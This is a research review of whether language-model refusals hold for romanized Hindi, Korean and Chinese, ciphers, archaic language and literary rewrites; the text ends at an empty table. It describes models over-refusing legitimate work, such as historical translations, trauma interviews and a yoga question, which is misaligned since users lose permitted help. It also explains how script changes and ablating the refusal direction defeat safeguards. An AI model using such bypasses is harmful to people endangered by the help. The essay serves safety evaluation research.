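Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1, covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, five of which use a non-Latin script. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of single harmful requests and refused 0 percent of the harmless ones. In the Claude app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figures were 99.53 and 0.34 percent.

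These figures combine all seven languages and do not separate misspelled or encoded requests from ordinary ones. None of the card's section headings mentions spelling or encoding. An overall rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare form of writing. If one request in 50 were in cipher and the model helped with every one, the overall rate would fall by at most two points. That drop is smaller than the gap between Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and the earlier Claude Mythos 5, which scored 97.09 percent. Fable 5.1 also scored lower than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and Anthropic attributes most of that difference to requests about illegal substances.

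The card also reports attempts to defeat the model's cybersecurity safeguards. An automated attacker from the company Gray Swan obtained useful information for only 2 of 200 queries, both on subjects with legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker had learned a wide range of strategies, so the result is good evidence about the safeguards as a whole. It is weak evidence about any one form of writing, because it is unclear from the description whether those strategies included disguised text.

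### Are stronger models less safe?

The argument that stronger models are less safe on unusual forms runs together two quantities that can move in opposite directions. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

rate of harmful help = r × h

where r is the share of harmful requests that the model understands and h is the share of those that it helps with. Suppose that a weak model understands 10 percent of requests in some cipher and helps with half of those. It gives harmful help 5 percent of the time. A stronger model understands 99 percent and helps with 8 percent of those, for a rate of about 8 percent. The stronger model is far better at recognizing harm and still does more of it.

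This can happen only while r is rising. Once a model reads a form almost perfectly, better reading adds no risk, and the rate depends on h alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already read Caesar and Morse that well in 2024. The risk from better reading should therefore be greatest with forms that models are only now learning.

Base64 fits the argument, since GPT-4 could follow instructions in it and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. But models that can read the same form can behave very differently, as Llama and Qwen did with the mathematical bold alphabet. Larger open models were also not consistently more robust to altered characters than smaller ones in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025). A model's training probably affects h more than its capability does.

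Still, h is not close to zero for some forms that the leading models can read. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that ciphers learned within a conversation can weaken or remove the safety behaviour of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Attack studies generally look for prompts that work, so they can prove that a weakness exists but cannot measure how often an ordinary harmful request would get through. Estimating that rate requires a fixed set of requests, chosen before anyone knows which will succeed.

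## Does refusal hold when a language is written in another script?

Many people who speak Hindi, Bangla or Arabic type it in Latin letters. Early phones and chat programs often supported only those letters. Indian scripts, with their vowel signs and joined letters, are still slow to type on a small screen, and many people first learned to type in English. Typing in Latin letters becomes a habit once someone's friends and family all do it. Arabic speakers also use digits for sounds that Latin letters lack. The digit 7 looks a little like the letter ح, a strong h, so "marhaba" (hello) becomes "mar7aba".

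Some languages have an official romanization, such as Pinyin for Chinese, but speakers of Hindi and Arabic mostly spell by ear when they use the Latin alphabet. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Hindi message asking what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer spells the word for "what" first as "kya" and then as "ky", drops a vowel from "karna" (to do) and shortens "nahin" (not) to "ni".

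The message comes from a set of 3,153 that Khullar and colleagues sampled from WhatsApp conversations with an Indian maternal health charity. People used Latin letters in 702 of 860 Hindi messages (82 percent) and 383 of 523 Telugu messages (73 percent), but in only 165 of 418 Marathi messages (39 percent). These shares are approximate because the sample covers one charity's users and the researchers balanced it by language and message length. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bangla speakers also routinely write in Latin letters.

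### Korean in Latin letters, French in Cyrillic

Ifebi and colleagues ran the broadest test of changed scripts, covering 18 languages. They started with 385 harmful requests in English and made a harmless twin of each by replacing the dangerous phrase. They then rewrote every pair in four ways:

- translating the whole request,
- translating only the phrase that differs between the twins and leaving the rest in English,
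- translating the request, translating it back and then translating it again, which leaves slightly odd wording,
- translating the request and then changing its script.

Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the prompts: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse.

When requests were simply translated, refusal depended mainly on how much text exists in the language. Llama failed to refuse about 8 percent of requests in the five languages with the most text and more than 70 percent in the nine with the least, including 97 percent in Zulu and 100 percent in Yoruba. The effect of translating only the key phrase varied less across languages.

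Changing the script had the most extreme effects, increasing refusals in some cases and reducing them in others. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that a model did not refuse.

| Language | Model | Translated, usual script | Translated, changed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 99 |
| Korean | Aya Expanse 8B | 14 | 98 |
| Yoruba | Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0 |

Llama also failed to refuse 99 percent of romanized Korean requests and 97 percent of romanized Chinese ones. The failure rate was 0 percent for French and Scottish Gaelic, as it was for Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a language's script and not on how much training text the language has.

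The results at zero are weak evidence for that conclusion. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little except the accents. Losing its accents could make Yoruba harder to read, but that seems unlikely to explain why Qwen went from refusing a quarter of the requests to refusing all of them. French was transliterated into Cyrillic letter by letter, including the silent e, so "un groupe" became "ун гроупе". French isn't normally written this way, and a model may refuse it just because it looks strange.

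Some of the figures for Qwen also contradict each other. Its refusal rate for changed-script Yoruba is 0, supposedly 38 points below its rate for English, which puts English at 38 percent. But its rate for romanized Russian is supposedly 48 points below English, which would make the Russian rate -10 percent. Russian is a problem for the conclusion in any case, because it has its own script, yet Qwen supposedly refused romanized Russian more often than English. There may have been an error in preparing or scoring these prompts.

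Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer as a successful attack unless the guard model WildGuard labelled it a refusal. Their high rates therefore don't show how often the models gave harmful help: at a rate of 99 percent, anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the answers could have been harmful.

Ifebi and colleagues checked whether the answers were coherent. A program discarded any answer that was shorter than 20 characters, contained too many invalid characters, was in a language other than English or the language of the request, or was in a language the program could not identify with reasonable confidence. Nearly all the answers passed, so garbled output does not explain the results. But a fluent answer to the wrong question would also pass, as would a request to repeat the question in English. The models also answered the harmless twins, but Ifebi and colleagues do not give those refusal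 rates, so the harm gap is unknown. Their analysis of the models' activations suggests that romanization destroys the internal signal of harm, which would also be expected if the models did not understand the text.

A model of this size understands some languages much better than others. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to summarize in English harmful requests that had been translated into other languages. Llama 3.1 8B identified the goal of 91 percent of the requests in Chinese and 85 percent in Hindi, but only 18.5 percent in Igbo, which, like Yoruba, is spoken in Nigeria. Much of Llama's 100 percent for translated Yoruba therefore probably reflects incomprehension. *TukaBench* (2026), which counts misunderstood and off-target answers separately, found that switching from English to African languages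 mostly increased these answers and did not consistently increase harmful ones.

Romanized Hindi and Korean are harder to judge because there is no test of whether Llama could read them. Llama can read Hindi in its own script, and it refused 85 percent of the requests written that way. If it could also read most of the romanized versions, the loss of refusal is real and very large.

### Whether to open a web page

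Nawal and colleagues have better evidence, from more capable models. They gave four commercial models from 2025 harmful requests in several languages, 296 in all. Each request came with the address of a web page that would help with it, and they recorded whether the model used its browsing tool to open the page. To test whether unfamiliar scripts explained why models opened more pages for requests in other languages, they also romanized the Hindi and Chinese versions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each model opened the page.

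| Model | English | Hindi | Hindi, romanized | Chinese | Chinese, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 67.2 | 23.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 39.9 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 64.9 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 91.5 |
| Average | 39.1 | 43.4 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 74.4 |

Translating the requests into Hindi raised the average by only about 4 points, but writing the Hindi in Latin letters raised it by another 26. For Chinese, the increases were 5 and 30 points. The words and their order stayed the same when the script changed, so differences in translation cannot explain the larger increase. The effect varied widely between models, with romanizing the Chinese requests adding 57 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

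A model can open a page and still refuse to help after reading it. It might also open the page because it is unsure what the user wants. All four models understood at least 96 percent of the Hindi and Chinese requests in their usual scripts, but nobody tested how well they understood the romanized ones.

There were no romanized harmless requests either, but the results for harmful requests limit how large the difference between the two could have been. In English, the models opened the page for about 95 percent of harmless requests, 56.5 points more than for harmful ones. Even if they had opened it for every harmless romanized request, the difference would have been at most 26 points for Chinese and about 30 for Hindi. Whatever the reason, the models distinguished much less between harmful and harmless requests in romanized text than in English.

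The researchers romanized the Hindi with ITRANS, a scheme that represents each Hindi letter exactly and marks long vowels with capitals. In ITRANS, "what should one do" would be "kyA karanA chAhie". The romanized Hindi people ordinarily type is less consistent but probably more familiar to the models, so the effect on real users could be larger or smaller.

### Harmless tasks under pressure

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) seems to have found the opposite, with jailbreaks succeeding less often in Latin letters than in native script. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, using native script, Latin letters and a line-by-line mixture of the two. The average rate of what the paper calls jailbreak success was 75.5 percent in native script, 41.6 percent in Latin letters and 48.8 percent in the mixture. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, for example from 80 to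 37 percent in Urdu and from 68 to 45 percent in Tamil. The rate fell by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B and by 9 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for Qwen 1.5 7B or for Sarvam 1, a model made for Indian languages.

These figures offer little reassurance about harmful requests, because the tasks in this part of the test were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took passages from Wikipedia and wrapped them in pushy instructions, such as an order to produce a certain format even if other rules forbid it. The model had to state in JSON, a structured data format, whether it was refusing, complying or abstaining, and "comply" counted as a successful jailbreak. One of their Odia examples says that doors help to keep a house secure, and a model that agreed to process it counted as jailbroken.

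A lower rate therefore means the models carried out fewer harmless tasks. They may have refused, abstained, or produced faulty JSON, which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted as abstaining. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri removed the JSON requirement, every model did at least 93 percent of the tasks, but they did not compare scripts under that condition. The drop looks more like over-refusal or trouble with the format than better protection. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do mention a dangerous request in Odia that several models answered when it was written in native script but often refused when it was written in Latin letters, but they give no counts.

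They attribute the drop largely to how tokenizers break up romanized text, but their own data support this only weakly. The change in a model's rate correlated at about 0.3 with the share of Latin letters in the prompt, but at only 0.09 with the number of tokens per character, which more directly measures how finely the text is broken up.

### Understood but misjudged

A model can also misjudge romanized text that it understands. Khullar and colleagues asked eight models to sort the charity's messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to decide. They scored the models with weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many cases of each class a model finds with how often its labels are right. The five strongest models scored on average 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on those in native script. The gap was usually widest in Nepali,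 where it reached 24 points.

Most of the extra errors were cautious. The four best models labelled 25.2 percent of romanized non-emergencies as having too little information, compared with 12.8 percent of those in native script. They recognized about the same share of emergencies in both scripts (65.4 and 66.8 percent). GPT-4o correctly described the question about the eighth month of pregnancy as a general inquiry, but still labelled it as having too little information. It correctly labelled a very similar Marathi question in native script.

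The script itself evidently caused most of the gap. Different people wrote the messages in each script, so the romanized ones might have been vaguer. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts of each language. Models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions. Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o convert the charity's romanized messages into native script. This raised GPT-4o's own score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0, about the same as for messages originally in native script.

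The most relevant comparison for safety covers only prompts that the model had understood. Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning about the translated prompts, and another model checked whether it had understood the patient. Khullar and colleagues kept the 1,527 pairs in which it had understood both versions. The score was 74.8 in native script, the same as in English, but 70.9 in Latin letters. It fell by 11.2 points in Kannada and 8.9 in Marathi, but rose slightly in Punjabi. The checking model agreed with people only 86 percent of the time, so some misread prompts probably remain. Still, the result suggests that a model's judgement can carry over to a new script less well than its understanding does, as mismatched generalization predicts for refusal.

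Converting every message to native script can make a model miss more emergencies. When GPT-4o had to rewrite each message in native script and reason about it before choosing a label, the share of romanized emergencies it caught fell from 64 to 52 percent. When Khullar and colleagues used this step only for messages that GPT-4o had first labelled as having too little information, the model caught 69 percent.

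They estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the 41 million people the charity has reached. The figure is based on one message per person and counts a drop in F1 score as an equal rise in the share of wrong labels, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

### A model that reads Latin letters better

Romanization can make a language harder or easier for a model to understand, depending on the model. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 53 Bangla insults to a student who had been called one of them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b explained 42 correctly (79 percent) in Bangla script and 51 (96 percent) in Latin letters. DeepSeek's model did equally well in both. The other three scored 11 to 17 percentage points lower in Latin letters, so the average for all five fell from 89 to 84 percent.

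Habib and colleagues think that gpt-oss-120b was trained on more Bangla in Latin letters, which is plausible because much informal Bangla on the web is romanized, and insults are informal. The test measures understanding rather than refusal. They also recorded how often the models repeated the insult and treat this as a safety failure, but a model can hardly explain a word without mentioning it.

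### Script or share of the data?

A language's share of the training data matters even when the script stays the same. English, Igbo and Haitian Creole all use Latin letters, but the four commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested opened the page for 39 percent of harmful requests in English, 73 percent in Igbo and 79 percent in Haitian Creole. Script also has its own effect. Rewriting Hindi or Chinese requests in Latin letters changed the models' behaviour far more than translating them from English had. Kabir and colleagues found a similar effect in Bangla, where six models labelled 47 percent of unsafe prompts as safe in native script and 63 percent when the same prompts were in Latin letters.

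The effect of script may still depend on how much text in a given language and script a model was trained on. Hindi is well represented on the web, but Hindi in Latin letters is probably much less common, and safety training may contain hardly any of it. Such differences in training data would explain why gpt-oss-120b read Bangla insults better in Latin letters, and why rare languages are a problem even in the Latin alphabet. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the training data. A developer could test it by adding harmful and harmless requests in romanized Hindi to a model's safety training, then comparing its harm gap in both scripts with that of an otherwise identical model.

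## Does refusal hold for archaic languages and historical spellings?

No published study seems to have measured how often models refuse harmful requests when only the spelling is changed to that of an earlier century. The closest studies also changed the vocabulary, the genre or the whole language.

### Three ways a text can be old

*AI-Driven Generation of Old English* (Salazar Alva, Núñez and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Old English sentence that means "the second answered him and said". The table compares this sentence with versions in which only the spelling or only the wording is old.

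| What is old | The sentence | What a model has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The second answered him and said | Modern English |
| Spelling | The seconde answerd hym and sayde | Which modern words the spellings stand for |
| Words and style | The second made answer unto him, and quoth | Words and phrases that have dropped out of use |
| Language | Se oðer him andwirde and cwæð | Old English, in which "oðer" (other) can mean "second" |

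Real documents often combine old wording with old spelling or script. Most King James Bibles sold today print the words of 1611 in largely modern spelling, while the first edition also had the old spelling. Ottoman Turkish differs from modern Turkish in both script and vocabulary. Tekgürler (2025) explains in *LLMs for Translation* that Turkey replaced its Arabic-based script with Latin letters in 1928, and a state committee then replaced many Arabic and Persian words. Turkish speakers today cannot readily understand an Ottoman text even in Latin letters.

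### How well models read and write old languages

On some narrow tasks, the best models read early English about as well as specialists. Middle English "lof" can mean "loaf" or "leaf", and "loues" can be a form of "loaf" or "love". Tichý and colleagues asked models to pick out real occurrences of four nouns, including "loaf", from such lookalikes. All but one model got more than 95 percent right, and the best got over 99 percent. An experienced postgraduate student scored 93 percent, and a professor of Middle English scored 99 percent.

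Some models handle Old English much better than others. "Handa" can be a singular or plural form of "hand", depending on the sentence. When models had to decide whether such nouns were singular or plural, the best scored about 98 percent, while Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller open model, scored 61 percent. The best model also found the right dictionary form for 98.7 percent of Old English words, with help from grammatical labels and an automatic dictionary check. These tasks test single words in context, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model would understand a whole request.

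Models seem to read Old English better than they write it. Salazar Alva and colleagues had Llama 8B translate in both directions and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases match a human translation. The model scored 46.9 into modern English and 29.1 into Old English. The comparison is rough because BLEU tends to give lower scores to languages with many word endings, but the model also repeated itself in loops and left passages untranslated. Further training on Old English raised the score for writing it to over 65.

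Only about three million words of Old English survive. Classical Chinese is far better documented, and *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1.66 billion characters of it. Even small older models could read some of it. In *AncientBench* (2025), Qwen-14B-Chat averaged 51.0 percent on questions about ancient Chinese, compared with 55.1 percent for people. The model scored higher than people on meaning (63.9 to 38.3 percent) but much lower on the shapes of characters (53.0 to 76.7 percent). Expert readers in *YRC-Bench* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen model struggled to translate into classical Chinese, though both improved a good deal when given an intermediate explanation of the meaning.

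Recent models can also read old handwriting. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* describes a test on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, which two historians chose partly because they doubted the models had seen them in training. *Gemini as Transcriber?* reports that the share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 11 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. Understanding what a document meant at the time is harder. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) gives examples of recent top models misinterpreting passages from early English books, but the historian who checked them used context the models did not have.

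A model's ability to read an archaic language matters more for safety than its ability to write it, because someone could ask a question in Old English and get the answer in modern English. If the mismatched generalization hypothesis is right, classical Chinese should be a greater risk than Old English, because models have seen a great deal of classical Chinese in pretraining and can read it well, while safety training probably contains little of it.

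### How models represent the past

*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models represent a language's historical periods as a gradual progression. If a model instead treated Old English as separate from modern English, its refusals might stop abruptly between the two. The researchers told models to write as someone from one of four periods, from Old to Modern, and gave them the same tasks each time. They compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In Qwen2.5-14B, the activations for successive periods lay along a smooth curve in both English and Chinese. Pushing the activations towards Early Modern English made the model write "thou" and "hath" without being asked.

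The curve comes from the model's own imitations of each period, so it may reflect how the model represents old language more than how it processes real documents. An and colleagues did not study refusal. Their result makes it plausible that refusal weakens gradually as language gets older, but nobody has tested this.

Training on old texts probably does not teach a model to refuse. Chen and colleagues trained a small model only on classical Chinese. Its score on a standard measure of surprise was 2.4 times higher for invented historical events than for real ones, so it had learned some history. But phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in only 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3 percent of its answers to familiar ones.

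The reason is that officials in classical texts often say 臣愚不知, "this foolish minister does not know", out of politeness before giving a detailed and confident answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have to be taught to admit ignorance. They did not test harmful requests, but models probably have to be taught to refuse as well. If so, an assistant that refuses in classical Chinese either learned to do so from examples in that language or generalized from another language. A program that counts refusals by searching for such polite phrases would also mistake some full answers for refusals.

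### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test that includes archaic language. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a publicly available safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite each one in five literary or scholarly styles. They sent the originals and the rewrites to 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of these models also judged all the answers by majority vote, and people settled the doubtful cases.

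The models gave unsafe answers to 3.8 percent of the original requests and about 55 percent of the rewritten ones. On rewritten requests, the rate was 9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 percent for GPT-5.4, 73 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates may not hold for the newer models that developers have since released.

Only one of the five styles, a theological debate in the manner of medieval scholasticism, uses archaic vocabulary. The other four (a science-fiction tale, bureaucratic prose, a text that needs interpretation and a stream-of-consciousness memoir) change the genre or style without making the language older. None of the five changes only the spelling.

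The scholastic style had the highest rate of unsafe answers, 64.7 percent, and the memoir had the lowest, 36.8 percent. If all five styles were equally common in the test, the other three averaged about 58 percent without any archaic vocabulary. The scholastic requests also differed from those three in subject and task, so their archaic wording may not explain the extra 7 points.

All the rewritten requests asked the model to analyse a text, which gave it a legitimate task to help with. This introduces competing objectives, the rival to poor generalisation as an explanation of why safety training fails, and Galisai and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark exploits both. The benchmark had no harmless requests in the same styles, so the harm gap is unknown. The rates of unsafe answers may also be somewhat too high, because the judges were told to call an answer unsafe when in doubt.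 The three judge models also graded their own answers.

### Whole languages

*Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts in classical Chinese can defeat the safeguards of several well-known models. However, these prompts differed from ordinary ones in much more than language, so the result cannot be attributed to the language alone.

Living languages with little text online may give a better idea of what to expect. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Belarusian is close to Russian, which may have helped the model recognise harm. By the same reasoning, the model should refuse more reliably in the English of 1600 than in Old English. But Tajik is a form of Persian written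 in Cyrillic, and its closeness to a much larger language evidently did not help. The model may also have misunderstood some of the Bashkir and Tajik requests that it was counted as complying with.

### When the harmful text is a historical document

Historians sometimes have the opposite problem, when models refuse to process documents about violence. The best-documented case involves a 1724 memoir by Osman Agha, whom the Austrians captured in a war with the Ottoman Empire and held for 11 years. Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, to translate the memoir into English one sentence at a time. After two attempts, 174 of the 755 sentences (23 percent) remained untranslated.

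Tekgürler repeated the test with a 1954 German translation of the memoir, and Gemini still left 19 percent of the sentences untranslated, so the age of the language was not the main cause. The rate for the Ottoman text may have been slightly higher because of how Tekgürler divided the texts. The German version had more than twice as many sentences, so each Ottoman sentence probably covered more of the story and had more chances to contain something objectionable. The blocked passages also corresponded to events in the plot. For instance, those marked as sexually explicit clustered where Osman Agha becomes close to an Austrian noblewoman.

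One Ottoman sentence shows how an old word can mislead a safety filter. In it, Osman Agha's captors take him to a blacksmith's workshop to put him in shackles. The Ottoman word for the workshop is "kerhâne", which means "brothel" in modern Turkish. This was the only Ottoman sentence that the filter flagged in all four of its categories (hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content). With the adjustable safety settings off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge". The model evidently understood the word from its context, while the filter probably took it in its modern sense.

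Other blocked sentences described crimes. In one, a speaker accuses someone of raping a young woman, and the filter rated it as highly sexually explicit. Translating a threat is closer to quoting it than to making it, but the filter seems to have reacted to the words themselves. Tekgürler warns that the resulting gaps in a translation are easy to miss, because a program translating a long text can skip a blocked sentence and carry on.

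Refusals also affect research on modern testimony. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), models asked to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence refused 44 percent of the requests on average. Explicit language and African American English, particularly one racial slur, made refusal almost certain, even though nobody used the words as insults.

Models do not always refuse outright. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models mostly added warnings and hedges when asked about books that American libraries had restricted. Sometimes an older text is easier to get than a newer one. Beliefnet (2026) reported that ChatGPT's voice mode would not read Bible passages aloud unless the user asked for the King James Version. The likely reason is that most modern translations are under copyright.

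### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of old spelling, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time. English and Chinese each allow four versions of the same request.

| Language | Spelling or script | Words and grammar |
|---|---|---|
| English | Modern | Modern |
| English | About 1600 | Modern |
| English | Modern | About 1600 |
| English | About 1600 | About 1600 |
| Chinese | Simplified characters | Modern |
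| Chinese | Traditional characters | Modern |
| Chinese | Simplified characters | Classical |
| Chinese | Traditional characters | Classical |

*Mood Matters* (2026) varies the grammar of JailbreakBench requests, both harmful and harmless. It makes seven versions of each, changing features such as tense or turning a command into a question. A test of archaic languages and historical spellings could start from the same requests.

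All four versions are necessary because the changes may reinforce each other. Suppose the harm gap is 80 points with everything modern, 77 with old spelling, 70 with old words and 50 with both. Old spelling alone narrows the gap by 3 points and old words alone by 10, but together they narrow it by 30. Comparing only the first and last versions would show the 30-point drop but not explain it.

The test prompts should use real historical spellings. Normalization projects have matched thousands of old spellings to modern words by hand, and a program could use those pairs to replace modern words with old spellings, choosing each spelling as often as writers of the time did. A second version of the prompts, with random misspellings that change the same number of letters, would show whether historical spellings affect refusal differently from other unusual spellings.

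A test in the spelling of 1600 would have to leave out requests about computers, along with their harmless counterparts, because "password", for example, did not yet have its computing sense. In classical Chinese, a writer has to describe modern objects in old words, and prompts about modern concepts were 2.5 times as surprising as ordinary classical ones to the small model that Chen and colleagues trained. Testing the same roundabout descriptions in modern Chinese would show how much of any effect comes from the paraphrase. Specialists should write or check the texts in older languages, since models still write these languages less reliably than they read them.

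The test must also check that the model understood each request. Asking it to restate a harmful request in modern English could trigger a refusal, as happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to decode ciphers. A more reliable check is to have the model choose which of four short summaries matches each request, whether harmful or harmless. The scoring also needs a category for responses that explain the request instead of acting on it, because a model might mistake a request in old spelling for a historical quotation.

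JailbreakBench alone would be too small to detect a modest effect. If a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones, the standard error of the difference between two harm gaps is about

√(4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.6 / √n

where n is the number of requests of each kind. With n = 100, that is 6 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 5 points, the standard error has to be about 1.8 points, which takes roughly 1,100 harmful requests and as many harmless ones. The true number is probably lower, because using the same requests in every version removes some of the random variation.

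## What goes wrong inside the model?

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English and answers the same request in romanized Hindi. The refusal rates don't explain why. The failure could have happened at any of three points:

1. The model did not understand the text.
2. It understood the text, but its internal state did not represent the request as harmful.
3. Its internal state represented the harm, but this did not trigger a refusal.

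Models often fail to understand altered spelling, as Maddula found with Base64, but this failure is rarely dangerous. The other two failures are more worrying. Mismatched generalization predicts both, because it is only the claim that safety lags behind ability.

If a model does not represent the harm in an unusually written request, developers need more or better training data in that form of writing. If it represents the harm but this has no effect on its response, a small adjustment might be enough. Researchers have to look at the numbers inside a model to tell the two failures apart, so almost all the evidence comes from open models, most of them fairly small.

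### Activations, probes and directions

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. It starts with a list of thousands of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. These lists are the model's activations. The layers also bring information from earlier tokens into each token's list, so the lists at the end of a request reflect the whole request. Researchers usually measure the activations there, just before the model starts to answer.

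A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on requests labelled harmful or harmless and test it on others. They usually measure its success by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A simpler way to choose the weights is to subtract one average from another:

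r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction v of length 1. The score of a request x with activation h(x) is its projection onto that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. In English, harmful requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones average (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The model refuses whenever the score is above 4.

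| Request | Activation | Score | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (5, 4) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 | Yes |
| Harmless, English | (2, 0) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2 | No |
| Harmful, another language | (4, 1.5) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.6 | No |
| Harmless, another language | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | No |

The model answers the harmful request in the other language because 3.6 is below the threshold. But a probe with a threshold of 2 would classify all four requests correctly. The activations contain the information that the request is harmful, but the model doesn't act on it.

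A probe can find information in a model's activations but cannot show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). At many points in each model, they calculated the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then kept the direction that affected refusal most. Removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

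Arditi and colleagues called this the refusal direction, although they calculated it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Some later papers call the result of the same calculation a harm direction, and they disagree about whether harm and refusal share one direction.

### Harm signals that fall short

Ifebi and colleagues, who tested three small models in 18 languages, also trained probes on the models' activations in each language to distinguish the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes' AUC was generally at least 0.85 from the early layers on, yet the models answered many harmful requests in these languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represented the harm, but that the signal along the refusal direction was too weak to reach the threshold for refusal.

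They also found that the angle between the English harm signal and that of each other language was 40 to 65 degrees for the languages with the most text online and close to 90 for those with the least. A signal at 60 degrees to the English direction has half its strength along that direction, and one at 90 degrees has none.

In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance in the late layers, so the harm signal itself was missing. Ifebi and colleagues say that romanization has the same effect on languages normally written in a non-Latin script. But their charts of probe accuracy, separation and angles cover only ordinary translations, so this claim has little published support.

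Even in the ordinary translations, most of the failures that Ifebi and colleagues classified by language and layer showed a weakened harm signal as well as a weak refusal signal. They found no case in which a strong harm signal failed to produce refusal. However, a probe trained within one language may have learned to spot particular words rather than harm, because the harmless twins differ from the harmful requests only in the dangerous phrase.

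In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) avoid that problem by finding the direction in some languages and testing it in others. They ranked 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and calculated one direction from the ten with the most text. Removing this direction cut refusal of harmful requests in those ten languages to nearly zero in one model and below 15 percent in the other two.

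They then applied the same direction to the six languages with the least text: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. It still separated harmful from harmless requests, mostly with an AUC above 0.85, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower, as in the invented example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though this took a larger dose than in the high-resource languages.

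Adding the direction to every request would also make a model refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the activations. Most of the training examples came from the ten high-resource languages, and the target language supplied another 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones. Their method adds the direction when the classifier detects harm and removes it otherwise. The table shows the results, with harm gaps in percentage points.

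| Model | Harmful requests refused, ten high-resource languages (%) | Harmful requests refused, six low-resource languages (%) | Harm gap, low-resource | Harm gap after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
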